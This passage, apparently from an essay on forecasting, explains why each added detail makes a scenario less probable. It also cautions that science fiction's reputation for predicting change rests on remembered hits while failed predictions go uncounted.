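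Every detail a scenario writer adds makes the whole story less likely, though readers may find the detailed version more convincing. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Such a story can still be useful if it makes people consider something a survey would not have asked about, as Leinster's did with the home computer network. Sarma and colleagues go further, saying that science fiction "has demonstrated predictive value" for sudden change, but their examples, cyberspace and social media, are remembered successes, and nobody has counted the predictions that failed.
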